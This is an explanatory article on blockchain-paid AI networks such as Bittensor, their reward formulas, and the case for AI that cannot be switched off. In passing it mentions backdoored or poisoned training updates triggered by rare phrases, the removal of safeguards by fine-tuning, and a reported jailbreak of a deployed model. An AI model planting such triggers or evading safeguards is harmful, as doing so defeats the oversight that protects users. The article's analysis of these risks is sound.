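# Blockchain-incentivized AI networks designed to resist shutdown and censorship

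## What these networks are and what they promise

A blockchain-incentivized AI network pays people in cryptocurrency to train AI models or to run finished models for others. Most participants do not know one another, and no company employs them. Software sets the rules for joining and the rates of pay, and a shared public ledger records what each participant has earned. Supporters hope that if no one owns the network, there will be no one a government or rival could force to shut it down.

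Bittensor is the best-known example. It is divided into subnets, which are separate markets that each pay for one kind of work, such as language modeling, image generation or protein folding. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 active subnets in March 2026, each with room for up to 256 participants. All of Bittensor's tokens, called TAO, were then worth about $3.4 billion.

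### Blockchains, tokens and stake

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. The software groups transactions into blocks, and each block contains a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes completely if anyone changes a single character of the original. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), published by the US standards institute NIST, explains that altering an old block therefore breaks the link to every block after it, so the other computers can easily spot and reject the change.

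The rule for choosing who adds the next block largely determines who controls the ledger. Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which computers race to solve a puzzle by guessing. Yaga and colleagues tried a toy version on an old computer, which took 10.7 million guesses and 54 seconds to solve it. A slightly harder puzzle took the same computer 934 million guesses and 78 minutes, though anyone can check a solution with one calculation. The computation required protects the ledger, because a cheat gains nothing by opening a thousand accounts if only computing power counts.

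Proof of stake uses money instead of computing power to decide who produces blocks. Participants lock up tokens as their stake, and a larger stake gives them more chances to produce a block. In the simplest design, someone with 42 percent of the stake produces 42 percent of the blocks. Under proof of authority, only parties on an approved list produce blocks.

A token is a unit of value recorded in such a ledger. A network can pay strangers in tokens because the rule for paying them is part of the software that every participant runs. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the first blockchain currency, Nakamoto let the producer of each block collect a newly created coin, since there was no central authority to issue coins. Bitcoin miners don't need a contract or a reputable employer to get paid, because other participants check each block, and the miner receives the coin if the block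 follows the rules.

This works well for Bitcoin because a puzzle solution is either right or wrong. Machine learning is harder to pay for because somebody has to judge whether an answer or a model update is good. On Bittensor, miners do the work and validators score it, and the network pays both in new tokens. According to Bittensor's *The network*, the work happens off the chain, on the participants' own machines, while the chain records who takes part and issues the payments. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes each subnet as a self-contained marketplace whose creator defines the miners' task and how validators score it.

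Anyone can register as a miner by giving up some tokens, with no application review. If the subnet is full, the newcomer replaces the lowest-ranked participant who is past an initial grace period.

Bittensor's markets are permissionless, meaning open to anyone who follows the rules, but only approved parties can write blocks on the chain that pays them. Bittensor's *Chain consensus* describes this as a proof-of-authority system, in which neither running a computer on the network nor holding TAO earns approval. Bittensor's *Questions and answers* identifies the Opentensor Foundation, the organization behind the network's early development, as the block producer. The roadmap projects a move to stake-based selection within roughly a year but gives no fixed date.

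### Training a model and running it

A language model is a program together with a very large set of numbers called weights. Training means finding good values for the weights. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text using an enormous collection of writing. This stage usually takes most of the computing. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples or feedback, for instance to make the model follow instructions or write better code. Inference means running the finished model to answer a query.

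These jobs place very different demands on a network of strangers. Machines that pretrain one model together must keep exchanging large amounts of data for weeks or months. A query takes seconds, and a single machine can answer it alone if the model fits on it.

A model's weights are files, and anyone who has all of them and enough hardware can run the model or fine-tune it without asking its makers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to those models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

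### What each project decentralizes

The most ambitious projects spread training across many participants. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026), who are building such a system, observe that most earlier systems keep the standard learning problem and change the infrastructure around it. Some give every participant a full copy of the model and combine the copies from time to time. Others, including Pluralis Research's, split the model into consecutive pieces and pass data from one participant to the next. Nous Research's Psyche coordinates training runs through the Solana blockchain. Prime Intellect has trained models on machines spread over several continents, and Gensyn works on ways to check that strangers did the training they want to be paid for. Several Bittensor subnets also train models. An early one, Subnet 9, ran a pretraining competition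 that Macrocosmos presented as a way to develop large open models in public.

Other networks, and other Bittensor subnets, decentralize model serving. A user sends a query, and a participant's machine answers it. The model may come from anywhere, including a large company that released its weights.

Akash, io.net and Render match owners of graphics processors with customers who rent them and decide what to run (Render began with 3D graphics). These networks make the supply of hardware harder for one company to control. But a customer can train a model on them as privately as on Amazon's cloud, and that model can still have a single owner.

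Not all of these projects have a token. Bittensor's token, TAO, trades on large exchanges, and its supply is capped at 21 million, as Weiss (2025) reported in *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer*. Akash, io.net and Render also have tokens that are traded. Gensyn held a public token sale in December 2025. At that time, Pluralis, Nous Research and Prime Intellect had no token on the market.

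Whether a network has a token is a poor guide to who can join it. Pluralis opened a 2025 pretraining run, Node0, to anyone with a suitable graphics card, and Prime Intellect accepted outside machines for its INTELLECT-2 model the same year. On Psyche, the person who sets up a run can open it to everyone or restrict it to an approved list. Akash lets any hardware owner offer machines for rent, while Render has accepted operators by application.

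### From volunteers to Bittensor

People donated computing time to strangers' projects before cryptocurrency existed. Folding@home, which began at Stanford University in 2000, uses volunteers' home computers to simulate how proteins fold. The work is easy to divide because each volunteer's simulation can proceed without waiting for another's. Training a neural network this way is harder, since every step starts from the result of the previous one. Hivemind, a software library from 2020, made it possible for volunteers to train a network together on donated computing time, even with unreliable machines and ordinary connections. Petals, which followed in 2022, also uses donated computing time, but to run large models. Each volunteer hosts a few of the model's layers and passes the intermediate result on.

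Bittensor added payment for participants. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, told Schwartz (2024), in *VCs are pouring hundreds of millions of dollars into Bittensor*, that he got the idea in 2015 while looking at Bitcoin, which had gathered more computing power than he thought any government or company could. He explained that "Bitcoin used incentive mechanisms." Steeves founded the project with Ala Shaabana, and the venture firm Polychain incubated it in 2019. Like Bitcoin's creator, Steeves set aside no tokens for insiders before launch, so that participants could earn new tokens, called TAO, only by mining. Investors bought in afterwards, and by April 2024 Polychain held around $200 million worth of TAO.

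*Incentivizing Intelligence* (Steeves, Shaabana and colleagues, 2022) reports that Bittensor went live in November 2021. A year later it had 4,096 peers, each running a language model. The peers queried one another, ranked the replies by usefulness, and earned tokens according to rank. The paper compares Hivemind with the way Bittensor's peers passed data and training signals to each other. The models often came from outside the network, since many peers could simply download GPT-2 or GPT-J, two open-weight models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and serve those. Subnets came later. Schwartz counted 32 in April 2024, and there were four times as many two years later. Steeves now heads one of them, Affine, according to his speaker biography for Paris Blockchain Week, *Jacob Steeves*, which also credits Bittensor with keeping AI "hard to coerce".

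### The promise of no central party

*BitTensor*, the founders' white paper (Rao, Steeves and colleagues, 2020), begins with the complaint that "a small set of large corporations control access to the best artificial intelligence". It proposes a "collectively run intelligence market" in which a digital ledger records the rankings and distributes rewards "in a decentralized manner".

*Bittensor* focuses on cheating by participants. The ledger cannot inspect anyone's model, so a group of peers could rank each other highly and collect tokens without earning them. To prevent this, the paper proposes paying much more to peers trusted by the holders of most of the stake, so that a clique with less than half the stake shrinks over time. In the paper's simulation, a clique that starts with 49 percent of the stake holds about 0.01 percent after a hundred rounds. This defense against fraud assumes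 that no one group holds a majority of the stake, and it does not address court orders or police raids. The version now on the project's website, by Rao, never mentions shutdown or censorship.

The stronger promise appears in *Bittensor Paradigm*, an undated essay on the same site. In it, Const calls customers' access "unclosable" and the network a shared computer "not directly owned by any single entity". Const is Steeves's online name, as the title of TAO Daily's *Jacob Steeves (Const) on Bitcoin Culture, Decentralization, and Bittensor's Revolutionary Impact* shows. Steeves argues in the essay that excessive central control, above all over AI, "poses the greatest risk to the human race". He told Schwartz much the same thing, saying the danger was not that AIs would take over the world, but that AI would concentrate power until everyone else was in effect a slave to a few massive companies.

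The founders have also described the absence of a central party as a future goal. In slides for an outside audience, Bittensor (2023) set out a plan for the Opentensor Foundation to "slowly release control" as the system became more settled. The approved list of block producers is part of the control still to be released. An "unclosable" network was therefore an aim when Steeves wrote about it, and his essay does not explain how the network would withstand an attempt to close it.

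### Three meanings of "cannot be shut down"

Resistance to shutdown can mean that no one can halt a training run, cut off a service, or recall a model's weights. A project may achieve one of these without the others, and anyone who wants to stop a model would have to take different steps in each case.

A training run needs machines that keep computing and exchanging results. It may survive the loss of one participant, much as Bitcoin survives the loss of any one miner, but it needs enough of them to stay. Toth and Oprisa simulated this for their own method with a small text model on a single graphics processor. When 86 percent of participants' updates arrived in time, the model learned about as well as with all of them. Below roughly 60 percent, its quality dropped sharply, and in a test where no updates arrived, it learned nothing. Results for a large model on real connections could well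 differ. Still, an authority would not have to find every participant to ruin a run, and if one party coordinates it, reaching that party might be enough. Halting the run would not remove copies of the model that participants have already saved.

An AI service can run for years after its model is trained, but only if someone hosts the model and users can reach the host. If one company hosts it, that company can refuse a customer or a whole country, or withdraw the model. If there are many independent hosts, a user refused by one can try another. Saying that such a service "cannot be cut off" may mean only that no one can exclude a particular user, which is a weaker claim than that no one can end the service for everybody.

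Once enough people have downloaded a model's weights, its makers cannot recall them, with or without a blockchain. If Bittensor had closed in 2022, the GPT-2 and GPT-J models that its peers were serving would have remained on Hugging Face and on many private disks.

Even a service that never releases its weights can leak some of what its models have learned. Rao and colleagues noted that models which rely on each other's outputs "must stay online", and proposed distillation as a way around this. A smaller model learns to imitate the network's answers and can then run without it. The imitation may be poor, but switching off the network would not remove it.

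Pluralis is trying to build an unextractable model, whose weights are split across participants so that none of them can assemble a usable full copy. Nobody could download such a model and keep it running at home, so it would last only as long as enough participants kept running their parts.

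## How a network pays strangers for machine learning work

A network without employees depends on strangers, so it has to pay them enough to stay without giving tokens to people who only pretend to work. Some networks can check the work mechanically. Filecoin, for example, pays people to store files and uses cryptographic proofs to confirm that they still have them. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains that AI work is harder to check because two honest validators may judge the same answer differently, and each may see only part of what the miners produce. A group of validators that inflates its friends' scores can therefore be hard to tell from an honest group with unusual judgments.

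Bittensor lets its validators disagree about how much a miner should earn, but it limits how far any of them can raise the miner's pay above the level that the holders of half the stake support.

### A round of payment on Bittensor

In a subnet whose miners answer questions with language models, validators send the questions, judge the replies and score each miner. The validators report only the scores to the chain. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, the chain normally pays out every 360 blocks, or about every 72 minutes.

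By default, only the 128 participants with the most stake in a subnet may score others, and each needs stake worth at least 1,000 tokens. The chain discards any score that a validator gives itself, except the subnet owner's, and any scores from validators who have sent nothing new for about 17 hours. It also rescales each validator's scores to add up to 1, so a validator can't gain influence by giving everyone high marks. A miner who loses its place just before a payout gets nothing for that period.

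Bittensor's documentation calls these scores "weights", but they have nothing to do with the weights inside a model.

### How Yuma Consensus combines the scores

Yuma Consensus is the formula that turns the scores into pay. For each miner, the chain looks for the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, where supporting a score means giving that score or a higher one. If $S_i$ is validator $i$'s share of the stake and $W_{ij}$ is the score it gives miner $j$, the consensus score is

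$$\overline{W}_j = \max\Bigl\{\,w : \sum_{i:\,W_{ij}\ge w} S_i \ge \kappa\Bigr\}$$

with the threshold $\kappa$ (kappa) set to 0.5 by default. The chain then cuts any higher score down to the consensus, which Bittensor calls clipping. It leaves lower scores alone:

$$\overline{W}_{ij} = \min(W_{ij},\,\overline{W}_j)$$

A miner's rank is the sum of its clipped scores, each multiplied by the validator's share of the stake. Its incentive, meaning its share of the miners' pay, is its rank divided by the total of all miners' ranks:

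$$R_j = \sum_i S_i\,\overline{W}_{ij} \qquad\qquad I_j = \frac{R_j}{\sum_k R_k}$$

Suppose three validators hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of the stake and give miner A scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. Validators with 70 percent of the stake gave at least 0.6, but only 20 percent gave 0.9, so the consensus is 0.6. The chain clips the third validator's score to 0.6. Miner A's rank is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.57. Without clipping, it would have been 0.63.

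To turn this into pay, the example needs at least one competitor. Let miner B receive the rest of each validator's scores:

| Validator | Stake | Score for A | A after clipping | Score for B | B after clipping | Share of validators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 54.9% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 29.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15.4% |

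Miner B's rank is 0.34, so A gets 62.6 percent of the miners' pay and B gets 37.4 percent. Clipping hardly changes A's income because it also reduces the high weight the second validator gave B. Clipping matters much more when a small validator backs a miner that no other validator supports. If the third validator gave all its weight to a friend and the others gave that friend none, the friend's consensus weight would be zero and the friend would earn nothing.

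The last column of the table comes from the validators' bonds. A bond is a validator's share in a miner it has backed, and it pays out according to how much the miner earns. The chain first works out the score it will use for the bond:

$$\widetilde{W}_{ij} = (1-\beta)\,W_{ij} + \beta\,\overline{W}_{ij}$$

By default $\beta$ is 1, so only the clipped score counts. The validator's newest bond is its part of the stake-weighted support for that miner:

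$$\Delta B_{ij} = \frac{S_i\,\widetilde{W}_{ij}}{\sum_k S_k\,\widetilde{W}_{kj}}$$

The chain then blends this with earlier bonds, and pays the validator a share $D_i$ of the validators' pay:

$$B_{ij}^{\text{new}} = 0.1\,\Delta B_{ij} + 0.9\,B_{ij}^{\text{old}} \qquad\qquad D_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\,I_j$$

Each update replaces only a tenth of the bond, so a validator who spots a good miner early keeps an advantage for a while after the others catch up. The percentages in the table assume that the scores have stayed the same long enough for the bonds to settle. Under that assumption, the third validator earns 15.4 percent of the validators' pay on 20 percent of the stake, because it lost part of its score for A.

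The same rule gives validators a reason to agree without doing any work. Testing miners takes time and hardware, and some validators have copied other validators' published scores instead. Bittensor can hide scores under a time lock until they are out of date. This helps most on subnets where the best miners change often, since old scores are still a good guide on other subnets.

### If one party holds most of the stake

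The result changes if the third validator holds 60 percent of the stake and the others hold 25 and 15 percent, with every score unchanged. Since 60 percent of the stake now supports a score of 0.9 for miner A, the chain clips none of A's scores, and A's rank rises to 0.765. For miner B, the consensus drops to 0.1, the majority holder's own score, and the chain cuts the other two validators' scores to match. A's share of the miners' pay rises from 62.6 to 88.4 percent, although no miner has done anything differently. If the majority holder gave B zero, B would earn nothing, whatever the other validators reported.

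The majority holder also receives 69.4 percent of the validators' pay, more than its share of the stake. The other two validators lose income for disagreeing with it, even if they are right. Clipping, like the defense in the founders' white paper, protects a subnet only from a dishonest minority.

Even an honest majority may slowly lose stake to a dishonest minority. In Bittensor's simulations of 512-participant networks, an honest group with 70 percent of the stake kept its share only if its own miners provided at least about three quarters of the useful work.

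A higher threshold would not solve the problem. If $\kappa$ were 0.7, someone with 60 percent of the stake could no longer raise a favorite's score alone, but any group with just over 30 percent could reduce a miner's consensus score to zero by refusing to support that miner. Bittensor's *kappa* explains that only the governance of the whole network can change the threshold, not a subnet's owner.

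Bittensor's *Releases* lists a planned alternative called Null Consensus, which subnets could choose. It would base miners' pay on the scores of the validator with the highest stake. That would be simpler, but one validator could then decide what every miner earns, even without holding a majority of the stake.

### How new TAO reaches the subnets

Bittensor calls newly created tokens "emission". The chain creates 0.5 TAO with each block, or about 3,600 TAO a day, half as much as before December 2025. The rate will halve again when issuance reaches 15.75 million TAO.

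Since the dynamic TAO upgrade in February 2025, each subnet has also had its own token, called alpha, and a pool where people can exchange it for TAO. The price of a subnet's alpha is roughly the amount of TAO in the pool divided by the amount of alpha in it. Miners, validators and subnet owners earn alpha, and a young subnet creates one alpha per block for them regardless of how much TAO it receives.

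New TAO reaches these people only indirectly. The chain adds some of it to the subnet's pool, together with newly created alpha, and spends the rest buying alpha from the pool. Both make it easier for a miner to sell alpha at a good price. In an example from *How emission is determined*, by the network-tracking website Taostats, subnet 64 received 0.05575 TAO from one block, about 11 percent of that block's total. The chain put 21 percent of this TAO in the pool and used the other 79 percent to buy the subnet's alpha.

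A validator's stake in a subnet is its alpha there plus 0.18 times its TAO in a general pool called root. Buying a subnet's alpha can therefore give someone a majority of its stake, and with it control of the scoring, even if they own far less than half of all TAO.

Bittensor's rule for dividing TAO among subnets has changed several times. Bittensor's *Emission* and Taostats' *Tao Flow & Net Tao Flow* describe the earlier versions.

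| From | What decides a subnet's share of new TAO |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The price of its alpha |
| November 2025 | How much TAO people stake in it, minus how much they withdraw |
| May 2026 | The same, after subtracting the chain's own subsidies |
| June 23, 2026 | The average price of its alpha, with a deduction if it withholds miners' pay |
| July 27, 2026 | The same, with a strong reduction for subnets below a threshold |

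The July rule uses what Bittensor calls an emission gate. If $s$ is a subnet's share of demand under the June rule and $\theta$ is the threshold, the chain multiplies $s$ by

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1 + (\theta/s)^3}$$

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A subnet at the threshold keeps half its share before rescaling. One with twice the threshold keeps 89 percent, and one with half the threshold keeps 11 percent. When the gate began, Bittensor placed the threshold where the leading subnets together accounted for 61 percent of demand. The current default is simply the share of the subnet in 32nd place.

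Bittensor complained in *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) that even unused subnets collected an income. That income had pushed the price of a place on the network to about 1,300 TAO, and many new teams borrowed to pay it. Bittensor calculated from live prices that the gate would raise the top eight subnets' share of new TAO from 32.8 to 52.7 percent and cut the share of the 94 subnets below the threshold from 38.4 to 12.5 percent.

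The gate may well discourage people from holding idle subnets, but it still depends on token prices. A high price shows that traders want a subnet's alpha, perhaps because customers pay for its service or because traders expect other traders to buy. The chain also gives more TAO to subnets with high prices, which supports those prices. The averaging protects against brief manipulation, but lasting enthusiasm can still keep a subnet's price high even if it does no useful work.

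### How a subnet divides its alpha

By default, a subnet's owner gets 18 percent of the alpha the subnet creates for participants, miners get 41 percent, and validators and the people who stake with them get 41 percent. Since October 2026, owners have been able to change the split once a week. They may take up to 33 percent, must leave at least 33 percent for miners, and can give validators no more than 50 percent.

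With one alpha per block and the default split, miners share 147.6 alpha every 72 minutes. Miner A from the worked example would receive about 92 alpha, worth about 5.2 TAO at Subnet 4's price in Bittensor's August 2026 snapshot.

Part of the validators' 41 percent goes to people for keeping TAO, the network's token, in root rather than for doing machine learning work. These people may have no connection with the subnet. Bittensor's *v441 upgrade* put these payments at about 983 TAO a day in July 2026, or 26 percent of new emission.

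Miners may not receive the minimum set for them. Validators can assign miners' pay to the subnet owner's accounts, and the chain then withholds it, which keeps new alpha off the market. Taostats' *The emission gate (spec 440)* reports that on July 27, 2026, 35 of the 128 subnets withheld all of their miners' pay, and the average share withheld across the network was about 43 percent. Under the current rule, a subnet that withholds all of its miners' pay normally gets no new TAO.

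### Why training is harder to pay for

A contribution to training is much harder for a validator to assess than an answer, which it can read and judge. During training, a computer measures how badly the model predicts some text (the loss) and calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce it. These adjustments form a gradient. To save bandwidth, participants in a shared run often train alone for a while and then send a pseudo-gradient, the total change in their copy of the model. This is a huge file of numbers, and a made-up file may look much like a genuine one.

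Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, points out that anyone paid for such files can save money by making them up instead of computing them. Long, who works at Pluralis Research, would ideally like each participant to send a proof that the calculation is genuine. The proof would have to take little computation to make and check compared with the calculation itself, and be much smaller than the gradient, because the network's connections are already a bottleneck.

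Cryptographers can prove that a computer ran a program correctly, but for neural networks, producing the proof has usually taken far more computing than running the program. This makes such proofs impractical for a network that pays for computing. Even a perfect proof would show only that a miner had followed instructions. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, note that existing verification methods don't allow for a miner who improves on the instructions, for example by training on more data.

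Spot checks are much cheaper. A validator repeats a small, random part of the work, and a miner whose results don't match loses pay or staked tokens. If validators check a fraction $p$ of the jobs, and faking one saves a cost $c$, cheating doesn't pay as long as the loss $L$ on being caught satisfies

$$pL > c$$

If the network checks one job in a hundred, the penalty for cheating must be more than a hundred times what a worker saves by cheating. A large stake lets the network check very few jobs, but it shuts out people who have good hardware and little money. Checking more often allows a smaller stake, but the network then spends more of its computing on repeated work.

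Unlike proofs, spot checks let most individual fakes through. That may be acceptable for an image or a single answer, but in training, a bad update can damage the shared model before anyone catches the miner responsible. Checks also need some tolerance because different processors round numbers slightly differently, and a clever cheat may be able to stay within that tolerance. Someone also has to check the validators.

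### Gauntlet

Gauntlet avoids these problems by paying miners for improving the model, regardless of how they do it. The Templar team developed it for Bittensor, and Lidin and colleagues, including Steeves, described it in a 2025 paper. All participants keep a full copy of the same model, and in each round they post their pseudo-gradients online for the others to download.

A validator first runs quick tests on many participants. It checks that each file arrived on time and in the right format. It also compares a few numbers from each participant's model with its own, to find anyone who has fallen more than about three updates behind. Each failure multiplies part of the participant's score by 0.75, so four in a row reduce that part by about two thirds.

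The main test takes more computing, so the validator applies it to only a few participants per round. It measures the model's loss on a small random sample of text, applies a reduced version of the participant's update, and measures again:

$$\text{LossScore} = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \eta\Delta, D)$$

Here $\theta$ is the current model, $D$ the sample, $\Delta$ the pseudo-gradient and $\eta$ a small step size. A positive result means the update helped. The validator doesn't need proof of how the participant produced the update.

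On its own, this test would reward copying, since a copied update improves the model as much as the original. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant its own text to train on, and the validator measures how much the update improves the model on that text and on text from elsewhere. An honest participant's update should usually improve the model more on the assigned text. Someone who copied another participant's update, or registered twice and sent the same file, should show no such advantage. The validator keeps a running average of these comparisons because a single one could easily mislead.

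The size of an improvement also varies a great deal from round to round, even when a participant does nothing differently. Lidin and colleagues found that the ranking of participants within a round was more reliable. Gauntlet therefore feeds these rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games that can compare players who have rarely met. In a simulation, the rating of a participant who processed twice as much text soon rose above the standard participant's, while the rating of one three steps behind fell.

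A participant's final score combines this rating with the average from the copying test. Gauntlet then subtracts the lowest score from each participant's score, squares the results, and divides the pay in proportion. If two participants have scores of 2 and 1 after the subtraction, they get 80 and 20 percent of the money instead of 67 and 33. This encourages someone with ten processors to run one strong participant rather than ten weak ones. It makes training more efficient but also favors people with more hardware.

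Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could take part, and the 15 highest-scoring participants contributed to each update. For the first half of the run, the model improved faster per round than one trained conventionally with the standard amount of text. Participants apparently responded to the payments by processing extra text or tuning their settings, though nobody could measure exactly how much text they used. By the end, the two models scored about the same on three standard tests.

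An attacker might still send one enormous update that outweighs all the others. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, Gauntlet scaled every contribution to the same size before combining them. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, instead scaled them relative to the median size, so that one abnormally large update could not dominate. They trained a much larger model, with 72 billion weights, and compressed the updates with a method called SparseLoCo. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round and Gauntlet used contributions from 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. The surplus left room to replace participants who dropped out and to reject poor or suspicious work.

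Neither run shows that Gauntlet would stop a careful saboteur. The 2025 paper acknowledges that some malicious behavior may escape the scoring and that one bad value may get through before a participant's score falls. The main test measures only how well the model predicts ordinary text. The validator would therefore pay for an update that improved those predictions but also taught the model to behave badly when given a rare phrase.

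The validators' decisions were also partly centralized. In the smaller run, several validators could influence pay through Yuma Consensus, but the one with the most stake chose which participants' updates entered the model. The researchers did this for simplicity and suggested that validators could share the job in later versions.

### Subnet 9 and IOTA

In Subnet 9, the early pretraining competition, each miner trained a whole model instead of submitting updates, and validators rewarded the best one. By August 2024, miners had produced models with up to 14 billion weights. These beat GPT-2 Large and Falcon-7B, which were already old by then, on a test of text prediction.

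The competition paid only the leading miner, as TAO Daily's *What's left when the winner takes all?* explains. Macrocosmos, which ran the subnet, eventually concluded that this encouraged miners to hoard their models. If a miner shared a promising half-trained model, a rival could copy it, improve it slightly and take all the pay. Many miners therefore spent money on separate models when they might have trained a better one together. Each also needed enough hardware to hold an entire model.

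*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes how Macrocosmos redesigned the subnet. IOTA divides one model into layers, the successive stages through which it processes text, and gives each miner a layer to train. Text passes forward through the miners to produce a prediction, and corrections pass backward through them. A miner earns a fixed amount for every backward pass it completes. IOTA does not reward miners for having a better private model, because no miner has a complete one.

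Gauntlet's main test doesn't suit this arrangement well, since one layer is useless without the others. IOTA uses spot checks instead. A validator secretly picks a miner, repeats part of its work and checks that the results are very similar. Miners don't know when they are being checked, so they can't limit their honest work to those times. The payment for each check expires after a set time, so a miner can't keep earning indefinitely from past good behavior.

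IOTA also has miners check one another when they combine their versions of a layer. It divides the layer into many small pieces and assigns one to every possible pair of miners. Both miners in a pair should calculate the same average. In a test with 50 miners, the 10 dishonest ones stood out because they disagreed with their partners. The duplication also protects against miners dropping out. If 10 percent do, more than 99 percent of the pieces still have at least one working miner.

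Macrocosmos wanted to add a method called CLASP, which would send each piece of text along a random route through the miners and record the loss at the end. A miner whose routes regularly produced high losses would come under suspicion. CLASP worked in a small simulation with five layers and five miners per layer, but Macrocosmos left it out of the first release.

Under the new payment rule, miners have no freedom to improve the training method, because a validator can check their work only if they follow the set procedure exactly. Quinque and colleagues accept this limit. On Gauntlet, by contrast, a miner with a better idea could earn more by using it. IOTA also relies on a central program, the orchestrator, to assign the layers, monitor progress and decide when to combine the results. Macrocosmos chose this over a fully peer-to-peer design because it made the miners easier to monitor and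 pay.

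## The case for AI that no one can switch off

Supporters of these networks consider any off switch dangerous because someone must control it. A company or government that can shut down a harmful AI can also shut down a useful one, and the people who depend on it may have no say.

### A banned reading tutor

The venture capitalist Fred Wilson gave a simple version of this argument in 2023. In AVC's *Software That You Can't Shut Down*, he imagines an AI that is better than people at teaching children to read. The authorities decide that humans should do this job, so they outlaw the AI and block access to it. Wilson argues that the ban would fail if the AI were a program on a fully decentralized blockchain. It would keep running as long as computers somewhere in the world maintained the blockchain, and anyone with internet access could use it.

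The tutor example is made up, but Wilson also mentions real bans on alcohol, on sex between people who love each other, and on books about racism. If governments have been wrong before, software they can't switch off would protect people the next time. The same design would protect harmful software equally well. Wilson accepts that there would be "no going back in the bottle" and counts this as an advantage.

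Another problem with the argument is that a blockchain's resistance to shutdown may not extend to the AI. Running a large language model on every computer that keeps the ledger would be extremely expensive, so Bittensor's miners run their models off the chain. After a ban, the ledger might survive while the tutor went offline because too few people dared to host it.

### Shared ownership

While Wilson worries about a government taking a good tutor away, Long's concern is that a few firms will own all the tutors. Students already ask AI models to explain integration by parts, and they may also ask whether oligopolies are bad. In the past they would have heard from competing teachers and books. If most schools rely on a handful of models, the companies behind them could shape what a whole generation believes. Bittensor made a similar complaint in its 2023 slides, comparing OpenAI to the 1990s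 internet provider AOL and calling both gatekeepers that limit access to information.

Long proposes Protocol Learning, in which many paid participants train a model together and share ownership of it. His company, Pluralis Research, is trying to build it. Shared ownership would stop one firm from deciding alone what the tutor teaches. But it might not give students more points of view. Long expects the largest models to come from pooling everyone's computers, and if the largest model is also the best, most schools may choose that one model.

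Long's argument about smaller countries is stronger. As training gets more expensive, these countries will find it harder to build leading models and will have to use other countries' models, with little influence over how those behave. He also points out that a government can overrule the companies on its territory. He thinks this may be reasonable for that country's own citizens, but most users live elsewhere and never chose that government. Under Protocol Learning, a small country could contribute computing power and get part ownership and a say in the design, without paying for a whole model.

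Long also thinks shared ownership would weaken the race between AI companies, in which each cuts corners on safety for fear that a rival will get ahead. If a network had more computing power than any company, he argues, companies would do better by joining it than by competing with it. This argument depends on the network being that large, and it leaves out competition between networks. Long wants participants to earn more when they produce a more useful model at lower cost. Safety testing adds to that cost, so two networks paid this way could also cut corners on it to get ahead of each other.

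### What a public recipe reveals

Companies usually keep their training data and methods secret. Users can check whether a model gives good answers in general, but it may still behave dangerously in rare situations, because someone planted that behavior or it emerged unnoticed. Protocol Learning would make the data, the model's design and the algorithms public. Long claims that this removes the "entire risk category".

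A public recipe would help because outsiders could, for example, search the data for propaganda and object to suspicious proposed changes. But the recipe only specifies what participants are supposed to do. Long's paper also warns that malicious participants may alter a model's behavior by sending false gradients. Since proofs of honest training are still impractical, they could do this without changing the public recipe.

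Even an honestly followed recipe doesn't reveal everything a model will do, and companies that know their own recipes are still surprised by the results. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* states, "We have no technical mechanisms to verify the integrity of an AI system." Testing the finished model is more informative, but Long wants no one to have the full weights. Outside researchers could question such a model, but they couldn't take a complete copy and examine how it works.

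Supporters can fairly reply that a public recipe is still better than a secret one, but a company could also publish its recipe without a token or a blockchain.

Long also wants to keep the weights out of reach because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. If nobody has a full copy, a person who wants to change the model needs the other owners' agreement, and Long expects them to refuse harmful changes. This protection doesn't exist on networks that use Gauntlet, where every participant keeps a full copy. It also doesn't stop users from getting around a model's safeguards with cleverly worded requests, which don't require changing the weights.

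Long's network would be hard for outsiders to control, but its owners would still control it, which conflicts somewhat with Wilson's hopes. The owners could block good changes as well as dangerous ones, and a majority of them might decide to withdraw the reading tutor.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a government cut people off from a useful AI. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations to defend their own systems.

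Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to do so.

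At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

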